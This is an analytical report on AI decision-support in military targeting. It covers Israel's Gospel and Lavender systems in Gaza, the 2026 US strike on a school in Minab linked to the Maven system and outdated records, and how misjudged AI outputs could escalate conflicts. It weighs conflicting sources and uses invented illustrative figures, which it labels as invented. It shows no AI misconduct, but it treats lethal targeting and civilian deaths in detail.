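+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call broke the stories on Gospel and Lavender. Their article on Gospel drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Its best-known figure came instead from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, who had told the news site Ynet that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six intelligence officers. Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. The IDF set out its position in a reply to the Guardian and in a longer statement (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026.

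| | Abraham's sources | Dwoskin's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates how likely a person is to be a militant | The same | A database that cross-references existing intelligence and makes no such prediction |
| Time spent on a target | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Three minutes to five hours, for suggestions from either program | No figure |
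| Evidence needed | Often only that the target was male | Two pieces of human intelligence, later one; at times only that the target was male | An analyst's independent examination and an authorised officer's approval |
| Errors | About 10% of cases | No overall figure, but an audit found a language tool less accurate than an officer | No figure; the tools reduce errors |

These officers said that people approved the names with little thought. In part of its denial, the IDF rejects reports that the programs select targets autonomously, which the officers did not claim. The two accounts directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant and whether its output was ever enough for an attack. The IDF cites procedures that bind all its intelligence officers, but these are weak evidence of what some 300 soldiers, working around the clock in the target centre, did in the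 first weeks of the war.

The testimony has gaps too. Abraham says he wants at least three sources for a claim based on testimony alone, but in the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own habits. Kahn and colleagues cite Dwoskin's article as evidence that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. The article only partly supports this. Three minutes is much longer than 20 seconds, but one of Dwoskin's sources also said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Amoroso and colleagues, by contrast, write that "it is known" that the systems err in about 10% of cases, citing only Abraham's article.

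In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with testimony from 24 anonymous insiders. The title is a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. The film adds less corroboration than one might expect from 24 sources, because it comes from the same journalist and, as The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out, the interviewees discuss many subjects. According to GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the military says that intelligence staff often saw only the early stages of planning and could mistake a preliminary estimate for a final decision. The film-makers reply that some of their sources took part in final authorisations and that they checked testimony against classified documents.

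Neither side has published Lavender's scores, the cut-off, the test behind the 10% figure or the files on individual targets. Outsiders therefore cannot check how accurate the program was, or how many of the people it marked were attacked by the IDF.

### An officer's bias or a commander's order

Suppose an officer approves a wrong name after confirming only that the target is male. If she had the time and the duty to look further but relied on the software's score instead of the evidence, she showed automation bias. But if her commander had told her to check only the target's sex, she was following an order, and her approval is weak evidence of how much she trusted the software.

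Most of the testimony suggests that orders led officers to rely on the AI-assisted target lists. Abraham reported that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. Two people told Dwoskin that the number of pieces of human intelligence required to confirm a prediction fell from two to one at the start of the war. An officer who worked on target production told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". In News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), Abraham says that his film is about policies and protocol, not individual error. Kahn and her co-authors doubt part of his reporting but reach a similar conclusion, that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted.

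Amoroso and colleagues also see automation bias. They suggest that officers copied superiors who approved suggestions readily. Officers also had a reason not to object, because they could blame the software if they approved a bad suggestion but would take the blame themselves if they wrongly overrode it. Accepting a list of names on a screen is also easier than making one's own assessment. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on the officers concerned, and the pressure to work fast came from their commanders.

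Records of individual decisions could help to show whether bias or orders better explain the approvals. If officers with several hours and access to the raw intelligence still approved names that the intelligence contradicted, bias would be the better explanation. Orders would be the better explanation if those officers rejected such names while officers ordered to make a brief check approved them. Dwoskin's range of three minutes to five hours suggests that some officers had time, but doesn't show how they used it. The soldiers who attacked without any corroboration may fit neither explanation, because they were breaking the one-source rule if it still applied to them.

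A commander who knowingly accepts that one name in ten is wrong has made a moral and legal choice about how many mistakes to tolerate, rather than misjudged the software. But commanders may also have trusted the software too much. A former senior official told Dwoskin that intelligence reports did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and from people, so commanders reading them could not have adjusted their trust accordingly.

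The war may also have made the scores less accurate. By late November 2023, 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes, according to United Nations figures cited by +972 Magazine. Changing address could raise a person's Lavender score, but it had become normal for civilians. It is not publicly known whether engineers corrected for this.

### From a cut-off to a number of mistakes

The figures in this example are invented and do not describe Lavender. Suppose a program's scores are accurate, so that 85% of the people who score 85, for example, really are militants. Suppose also that 10,000 people score between 90 and 100, 10,000 between 80 and 90, and 10,000 between 70 and 80, and that 5%, 15% and 25% of these groups, respectively, are not militants.

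| Cut-off | People marked | Wrongly marked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 15% |

The expected number of wrong names is the number of people marked multiplied by the error rate. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 raises the overall error rate by only five percentage points, but one in four of the added names is wrong. A check removes only the mistakes it can detect. If a fifth of the 2,000 wrong names at a cut-off of 80 belonged to women, checking that every target was male would remove 400 and leave 1,600.

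Setting the cut-off also requires a judgement that test data can't provide, about how bad a wrongful attack is compared with leaving a militant alone. By the same rule that applies to acting on an alert, a cut-off of 80% suits someone who considers a wrongful attack four times as bad, and a cut-off of 70% suits someone who considers it about 2.3 times as bad.

Democracy Now! reports that Lavender's list had up to 37,000 people on it, so a 10% error rate would mean up to 3,700 errors. This is not an estimate of people killed by mistake, because the IDF did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. The "errors" also included people with a loose connection to militant groups, so the figure depends on who counts as a militant.

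The rules for approving strikes also contributed to civilian deaths. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October allowed mid-ranking officers to authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to an investigation that GreatReporter describes. The IDF says that such numbers determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive. On either account, officers could knowingly approve strikes that would kill a suspect's relatives, so even a list with no wrong names would not have prevented those deaths.

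Software also supplied some of the estimates of civilian harm. A soldier told Dwoskin that his unit assessed about 50 buildings by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and dividing the resulting number of people by the district's estimated population. A building at 25% occupancy or less got a green light, meaning it could go to a commander for a decision. A building that normally housed 100 people could therefore get a green light with 25 still inside. The method also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out, which happens more often during wartime power shortages.

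### Effects on the scale and spread of the war

The IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, according to its spokesperson, or about 430 a day. In its 2021 campaign in Gaza, it attacked about 136 a day. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets of military value after days or weeks of attacking 100 to 200 a day. Two people told Dwoskin that Gospel refilled the target bank, so the bombing could continue without interruption. The software therefore probably helped sustain the intensity of the war.

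It is not known how much Gospel increased the number of targets attacked. At Kochavi's rate of 100 targets a day, it would have produced 3,500 in 35 days, less than a quarter of those attacked, but the IDF announced on 2 November that Gospel had helped with 12,000. Commanders had also widened the range of permitted targets and accepted more civilian deaths. Attacking "power targets", which +972 Magazine describes as high-rises and public buildings, was a policy choice regardless of what software located them. The IDF classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days as power targets.

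RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, finds that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The IDF replies that its tools have minimised collateral damage. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told Dwoskin that finding targets faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. Testing either claim would require comparing strikes that relied on the software with similar ones that did not, and no such comparison is public.

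No public evidence shows that a wrong suggestion from Gospel or Lavender brought another country or armed group into the war. A different kind of over-reliance may have contributed to the war's outbreak. Two former senior commanders told Dwoskin that the intelligence service's focus on AI was a significant reason why Hamas took Israel by surprise. An analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with her unit's top commanders in time. The commanders' view deserves some caution. The reforms behind that focus had also pushed out several leaders whom the service considered resistant to AI, and the analyst's warning failed because of how senior officers treated their staff rather than a program's wrong answer.

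## The Maven system and the Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American intelligence records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Some of the staff who prepared the attack reportedly expected their software, the Maven Smart System, to warn them about outdated records. The company that makes Maven says it was not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence.

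Nearly all the public evidence about the causes comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources were officials directly involved in the inquiry, and more than two dozen other people described targeting procedures or gave background.

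### What Maven takes in and recommends

Maven, made by the American company Palantir Technologies, lets military staff plan and follow an operation in one place. It combines more than 150 data inputs. According to Air Force Times, these include satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, and Maven uses them to classify targets, recommend weapons and put together packages of strikes.

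Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). US Central Command (Centcom) carried out the American attack. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said humans kept the final decision on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. On that description, Maven is a decision-support system, but software that ranks a long list of possible targets also influences which ones people consider first.

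Accounts differ on the role of Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. According to the New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A point of interest is a place for an officer to examine, while a target is a place that someone proposes to attack, but the distinction matters less if officers have no time to examine anything. The New York Times is the better source because it did its own reporting, whereas The Decoder summarises other outlets. Neither account connects Claude's output to the decision on the Minab school.

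The published figures on Maven's accuracy predate the war, so they don't show how well the software performed in Iran. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The figures also measure a different skill from the one that mattered in Minab, because a program that recognised every tank in a photograph could still be unable to tell that a building on an old list of bases had become a school.

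### How the records missed a school

The school building was once part of the neighbouring IRGC base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), and images from three years later show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that anyone using Google Earth could see an outdoor play area from 2017. Together with Bloomberg's account, these reports show how far the site and the American record of it had drifted apart:

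| Year | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the IRGC compound | A military facility |
| 2016 | A fence and a new entrance separate it from the base | No change |
| 2017 | Builders appear to have finished the walls and entrances, and a play area is visible | No change |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | No change |
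| 2019 | The signs of a school remain | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool, but the targeting database stays the same |
| 2026 | A working school with its own website | Still an IRGC facility |

The analyst's note had no effect because the tool was not linked to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites a US official who told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school but that the finding did not spread far enough between agencies. The people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

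The main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system. The Decoder reports that GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and that some of the target data the US used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry.

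The age of the satellite image may not fully explain why the school was hit. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. Such an image would date from about 2019, when the walls and playground had been visible for at least a year. Perhaps the image was older than reported or too blurred, or perhaps someone looked at it expecting to see a base. In that last case, a newer image might not have helped unless the person checking it had asked what the building was now used for.

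Other details of the error remain unclear. Centcom created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA information, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. But Gizmodo notes that in March investigators did not yet fully understand how the wrong information had reached Centcom. One source told the Washington Post (2026) that officials had thought the building was an arms depot, and another said there was initially confusion about why it was on the target list.

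### The attack and its victims

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and teachers in Minab telephoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across Iran were closing. A Minab resident told the Associated Press that one father collected his ten-year-old son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Other parents were still arriving. Iranian authorities said the first strikes in the area came at about 10:45.

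Officials cited by Bloomberg say that two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds. The legal publication Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound as a whole, and the Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school itself. Newswav's satellite analysis shows at least six precise strikes on the naval base next door. The strike on the school therefore probably landed where its planners had aimed it.

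Casualty figures also vary, partly because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet.

| Source of the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a London-based research group, as reported by the Associated Press | 157 identified, 157–168 estimated | 123 identified |
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, as reported by the Associated Press | 168 | Not given |
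| Iranian state media, as reported by CNN | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Iranian authorities, speaking to the New York Times | At least 175 | Not given |

Airwars has the best-supported figures because it spent months establishing the victims' names. All 123 children were 13 or younger, and the 34 adults included 26 staff and five parents. If Airwars's upper estimate of 168 deaths is right, the report of 168 children plus 14 teachers must be too high, and someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Human Rights Watch (2026), which cites the figure of 175, matched some names on victim lists with details on body bags and caskets.

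### The warning that staff expected

In the days before the war, the Minab site went into Maven with other potential targets, still labelled as an IRGC facility, and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind the targets. They could not explain where this expectation came from.

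If the officials are right, these staff misjudged what the system checks for, and would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that a record was current. Suppose that 5% of old records are wrong, and that a planner believes Maven catches nine in ten of them without raising false alarms. She would put the chance that an unflagged old record is wrong at about 0.5%. If Maven does not check for old data, the chance is still 5%.

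Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts offered a partial explanation. They said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but people who use such tools often come to understand them in a way that differs from the contract. Maven's users could easily make this mistake, because a program that brings together 150 inputs can look as though it compares them with one another. A planner who sees one coherent picture may assume the software has resolved any contradictions.

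Trusting a missing alert in this way would produce an error of omission. It also fits the stricter definition of automation bias better than the Patriot crew's attack on the Tornado does, because the planners had days rather than one minute, and contrary evidence was available. A Reuters investigation found that the school had a website and was active on social media. This would be the weak kind of bias, in which people never look at the evidence. However, the officials did not say how many staff misunderstood Maven, or whether any of them handled the Minab record.

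CNN's reporting is hard to reconcile with this account. Three sources said that senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and had bypassed them for "expediency". Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to two of the sources, the rush to provide targets at the start of the war led to the decision, and it contributed directly to the attack on the school. According to The New Arab's summary of CNN's report, the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence.

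Both accounts could be true if that platform was separate from Maven. Commanders could have dismissed alerts on that platform while staff using Maven saw none and took this to mean the data was current. But if the alerts appeared in Maven, staff who expected it to flag stale data would have been right, and the failure would lie with those who ignored the alerts. Neither report identifies which software produced them. Publishing the alerts for the Minab record, and naming the programs that displayed them, would resolve much of the disagreement.

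The commanders' mistake was under-reliance if they dismissed a correct warning because they doubted it. If they dismissed it because checking would take too long, they decided to accept the risk, a decision much like the orders that reportedly limited checks on target lists in Gaza. CNN's use of the word "expediency" suggests that they dismissed it to save time.

Such a warning would not have proved that the Minab site was civilian. If most records were old, most would have triggered an alert, and few of those alerts would have concerned a school. But the recommended response was to check again, and the extra work is small compared with the harm of a wrongful strike. If each check had taken half an hour, 1,000 targets would have required 500 hours of work, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. This assumes that enough qualified people were available. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once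 ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme the system is named after, said that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill targeting jobs, but he still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations collapsed shortly before the war, leaving only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

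Maven made this pace easier to achieve. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. That figure does not include the time spent checking whether each building was still military. The time saved could in principle have gone into such checks, but officials cited by Bloomberg said the order for a huge first strike had shortened the whole schedule.

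A longer list also makes at least one serious mistake more likely, even if the quality of the records stays the same. If each of *n* targets independently has a probability *e* of being a wrongly classified civilian site, the chance that the list contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

For 1,000 targets, an error rate of one in 10,000 gives about a 10% chance of at least one mistake. An error rate of one in 1,000 raises the chance to about 63%, and one in 100 makes a mistake almost certain. The real rate for the Iranian targets is not public. At any given error rate, more targets mean a higher chance of a mistake, so a commander who adds targets needs better records or more checking to keep the risk the same.

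Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under President Biden, told Bloomberg that haste can lead to errors. In remarks quoted by NDTV, she distinguished targets planned in advance from those that appear during combat. The United States chose when to begin the war, so its planners did not face the unavoidable deadline that a Patriot crew faces when a missile is approaching.

The site still passed through several stages of human review. The American military's "kill chain", the sequence of steps from intelligence to attack, traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the site's military label stayed high throughout. Five reviewers would all have missed the error only about 3% of the time if each independently had an even chance of spotting it, but every time if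 they all trusted the same database entry. A lawyer relying on that entry could correctly judge that an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target and still approve an attack on a school.

Target vetting, an optional step that examines the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target, might have provided a more independent check. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom requested it. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refers to the school's inclusion on "lists of verified targets", which suggests that the label "verified" was less reliable than it sounded.

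### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon also had specialists in protecting civilians, but none of them reviewed the Minab site. These teams work with commanders during target planning and help confirm that targets are military, according to Michigan Public (2026). They also help draw up lists of places that forces must not attack, including schools, and suggest smaller or more precise weapons. In a 2019 law, Congress directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration expanded the work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021.

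Hegseth dismantled most of these units. Their combined staff fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten to one. Wes Bryant, a senior adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, lost his job in the cuts in spring 2025, according to ProPublica. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed the missing review both to the lack of staff and to a decision not to involve the civilian-harm specialists in planning and operations.

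Nobody knows whether a review would have saved the school. Reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and one would have included mapping the site's civilian surroundings, which is likely to turn up a playground or a school website. But Bryant told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there, and that the cuts stopped his office's work on updating it. A reviewer who only checked the target against that list might have found nothing.

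The wrong database entry is the best-established cause of the attack, since almost every account agrees on it. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams are also well documented, but their effect on this strike is uncertain. The evidence for over-reliance on Maven is weaker. It comes from officials familiar with the inquiry, which makes it more credible, but they have described an attitude among some staff rather than a particular decision about the school.

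### Was Maven to blame?

Two weeks after the attack, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human mistake in wartime. In September, officials involved in the inquiry named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes. The two statements are less contradictory than they look. AI did not create the false label, which existed years before anyone entered it into Maven. The September officials were describing how people used the software after that, and they could draw on months of interviews that were not available to the earlier officials.

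Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence that Maven was to blame for the strike. No official has publicly described a malfunction, but the officials' criticism was about what staff believed Maven would check. Whether Palantir contributed to that belief depends on how its training, displays and employees presented Maven to Centcom's staff. Several former senior military officials now work for the company. Some of them have high-level security clearances and keep the software running at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa. The published accounts don't include what these employees told users about the software's limits.

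Cooper's statement that people made the final decisions is consistent with everything reported so far. It addresses whether an AI system attacked the school by itself, which nobody involved in the inquiry has claimed, but not how much the people who approved the target knew about the evidence for it.

It is also unproven that Maven nominated the school. The site was already in American records as a military facility, and Kaine's letter refers to preselected target lists, so Maven probably did not discover it. Maven may have moved it up the list for the first day, or staff may already have given it a high priority because the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list of things to destroy. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the ongoing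 investigation. Comparing the list that went into Maven with the ranking that came out would show how much difference the software made.

### The United Nations' findings

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that the United States had failed in its duty to do what it could to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to the Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That finding also covered a strike in Lamerd on the same day as the school strike, in which a weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 people.

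The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires for a conviction. The Defense Department declined to comment. A senior administration official said that the United States does not target civilians, but this does not answer the mission's main criticism, which concerns the effort to find out who was in the building. Under the laws of war, as Human Rights Watch explains, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The absence of a warning on the screen is therefore not enough to meet a commander's duty. CNN's account also matters to the legal case, because a warning that commanders saw and bypassed would be stronger evidence of a failure to verify.

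President Trump has not accepted American responsibility and has suggested that Iran was to blame. In a July interview, he said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. He conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be "AI generated".

### The checks Palantir added

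After the strike, Palantir gave Maven functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. If Maven had no such functions before, the staff who expected it to make these checks were mistaken. Their expectation was not absurd, though, since Palantir built something close to what they expected within about seven months.

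There are no public test results for the new functions. How useful the functions are depends on how many wrong records they catch and how many good ones they flag by mistake. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are outdated, and the software catches eight of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Staff would then have about 58 flagged records to examine, a manageable number. Two outdated records would remain among the 942 unflagged ones, and staff might look at those less carefully than before because they would have good reason to think Maven had checked them.

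The functions also cannot use information that Maven does not receive. An analyst's note like the one from 2019 would help only if the tool that held it fed into Maven, directly or through another database. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any discrepancies. This check would have had a good chance of catching the Minab error because it uses evidence from outside the military's own records.

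### An inquiry still unpublished

The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Centcom. The general submitted the findings to Centcom in April, and they stayed there. A US official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved many layers of the military.

CNN's sources said Centcom had allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews had revealed, even though other commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. Centcom also had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which the DIA reviews all the relevant intelligence. The official said the special inquiry took the place of this stage. The sources suspected that leaders feared an embarrassing result, because a similar DIA assessment in 2025 had contradicted Trump's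 claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director then lost his job.

Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. In June, senators proposed withholding Hegseth's travel money until he submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November midterms at the earliest.

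As of early December 2026, after the elections, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published the report. The defence bill might not compel it to do so soon, because the bill's future was still uncertain in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). After the Kabul strike in 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

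### Iran's response

The documented effects on Iran's behaviour are in its propaganda and diplomacy. The national football team arrived at the World Cup wearing pins marked "#168", and the Iranian delegation that negotiated a pause in the war called itself "Minab 168". The Associated Press also reports that parents had to attend a mass funeral and that state media called the children martyrs. The delegation's name shows that Iran wanted to remind the Americans of the strike, but it doesn't show that Iran asked for different terms because of it.

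There is no good evidence that the strike changed how Iran fought, and the Associated Press's reconstruction does not link any Iranian attack to the school. Any such effect would be hard to isolate, because the school was one of more than 1,000 places hit on the first day. Iran attacked US bases across the Middle East in the opening hours of the war, in what an Army report obtained by CBS News calls the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. On 1 March, the day after the Minab strike, a drone killed six US soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Soldiers told CBS News, for *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, that American intelligence had reported before the war that the post was on an Iranian target list, so the timing of the attack is not good evidence that it was revenge for the school.

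## How a misjudged system can widen a crisis

Iran did not widen the war after the Vincennes shot down its airliner in 1988, and there is no good evidence that the Minab strike changed how Iran fought in 2026. The argument that misjudged software could widen a conflict therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how crises unfold and on war games, in which people play the governments and commanders of an imagined conflict. Michael Horowitz (2026) reviews the arguments about nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in the Texas National Security Review. He concedes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect the risk of nuclear war.

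### From an output to a response

Suppose software labels a column of missile trucks as preparing to launch when their crews are on a routine exercise. Five things have to go wrong before this label widens a conflict.

| Link | In the example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| System output | The software mislabels the trucks. | Testing on exercises as well as attacks, and a display of how uncertain the label is |
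| Human reading | Officers treat the label as fact. | Evidence from a source that the software does not use |
| Action | Their government bombs the trucks. | A step it can reverse, such as moving its own forces out of range |
| Opponent's reading | The opponent takes the bombing for the start of an invasion. | A quick admission of the mistake, with proof |
| Response | The opponent attacks the bombers' airfields. | Forces that can survive an attack, so that waiting is safe |

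Most wrong outputs will never get that far. Imagine 20 of them in one crisis. Officers believe a quarter, and their government uses force on a fifth of those it believes. The opponent takes half of these attacks for deliberate aggression, and widens the conflict in half of those cases. The expected number of escalations is

20 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25

Halving any one of the four rates halves the result, so a government can reduce the danger without perfecting the software. But a crisis is likely to raise several rates at once, because frightened people with little time check less and suspect more. If all four rose by half, the result would be about 1.27, five times as high. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates.

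### Acting on a false warning

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania describes a scenario in which an AI system reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the short stretch of Polish–Lithuanian border that links the Baltic states to their NATO allies by land, and proposes several defensive options. With only minutes to respond, commanders cannot verify the report or consult their contingency plans, so they might depend on the system entirely. The time limit is not very realistic for tanks, which take hours to advance and which soldiers on the border would see, but it fits a missile attack much better.

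If the report is false, the defenders start the fighting while believing that the other side has already attacked. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* treats this as a route to inadvertent escalation, in which the bad information comes from an AI system that is insecure, inadequately trained or unsuited to the problem. All three faults are plausible in missile warning. Horowitz points out that engineers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there are so few real ones. An adversary, or a third party that wanted the two countries to fight, might also feed it false signals.

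Even a cautious reaction to a false alarm can alarm the other side. If one side sends its bombers into the air as a precaution, the other side's sensors will detect them. Its software would then be right to report unusual activity, and its officers would be right to believe the report. The false alarm has then produced real evidence of danger, which makes the original mistake harder to find.

Benjamin Zala, a political scientist at Monash University, proposes limiting what governments use AI-assisted warnings for. His brief appears in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy recommendations prepared by Toni Erskine of the Australian National University. He thinks calculating how to evade an attack is a suitable use. A false warning would then lead a government to move a submarine or a missile truck instead of launching a weapon.

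### Expecting a quick victory

A system can also misjudge how a war would go. The threshold rule for acting on an alert applies to starting a war as well. A government that attacks wrongly suffers the loss from a long war, and one that holds back wrongly forgoes the gain from a quick victory. If the loss would be three times the gain, the threshold is a 75% chance of a quick victory. A planning tool that puts the chance at 85% makes the attack look worthwhile. If the true chance is 60%, the government should have stayed at peace, and it may discover this only after the fighting has started.

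If staff run ten plans through the tool and pick the one with the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, even if the tool's scores are right on average.

Nuclear forces are an especially dangerous case. Many states keep some missiles on trucks or submarines to preserve a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz worries that a military might overestimate how well AI lets it track these weapons and so take more chances in a crisis. Suppose that an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 50 missile trucks, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and on average two or three would survive to fire back. But a leader who sees "95% tracked" on a screen could easily believe that none would survive. Horowitz adds that even a located truck can escape by driving away while the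 attacker passes on its position and the weapon is in flight.

An opponent may also overestimate a country's AI system. Geist and Lohn (2018), writing for the American research organisation RAND, argue that the perceived potential of an AI capability affects deterrence whether or not the capability exists. A government that wrongly believes the system can locate its truck-mounted missiles might fire them early for fear of losing them.

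Research in international relations suggests that overconfidence makes war more likely, but it does not show that software makes leaders more overconfident than generals and advisers already do. CSET recommends using AI for narrow questions and leaving people to interpret an adversary's intent. In this case, software could estimate how long an advance would take, while people judged whether the enemy would then surrender. People can also misjudge this, but they are less likely to express their judgment as a precise percentage.

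### Disbelieving a correct all-clear

Under-reliance can start a war as well. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbour's exercise is cover for an attack, and would strike first if it put the chance above 10%. Its software examines the troop movements and reports an exercise. In tests, the software gave this answer for 90% of real exercises and, wrongly, for 10% of attack preparations. The chance of an attack should now be

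(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

A government that updates its estimate after the report will wait, but one that dismisses the report will still put the chance of attack at 20% and strike a neighbour that was not going to attack. Horowitz sees a similar danger in missile warning, where officers who trust a good system too little might not use it to expose a false alarm.

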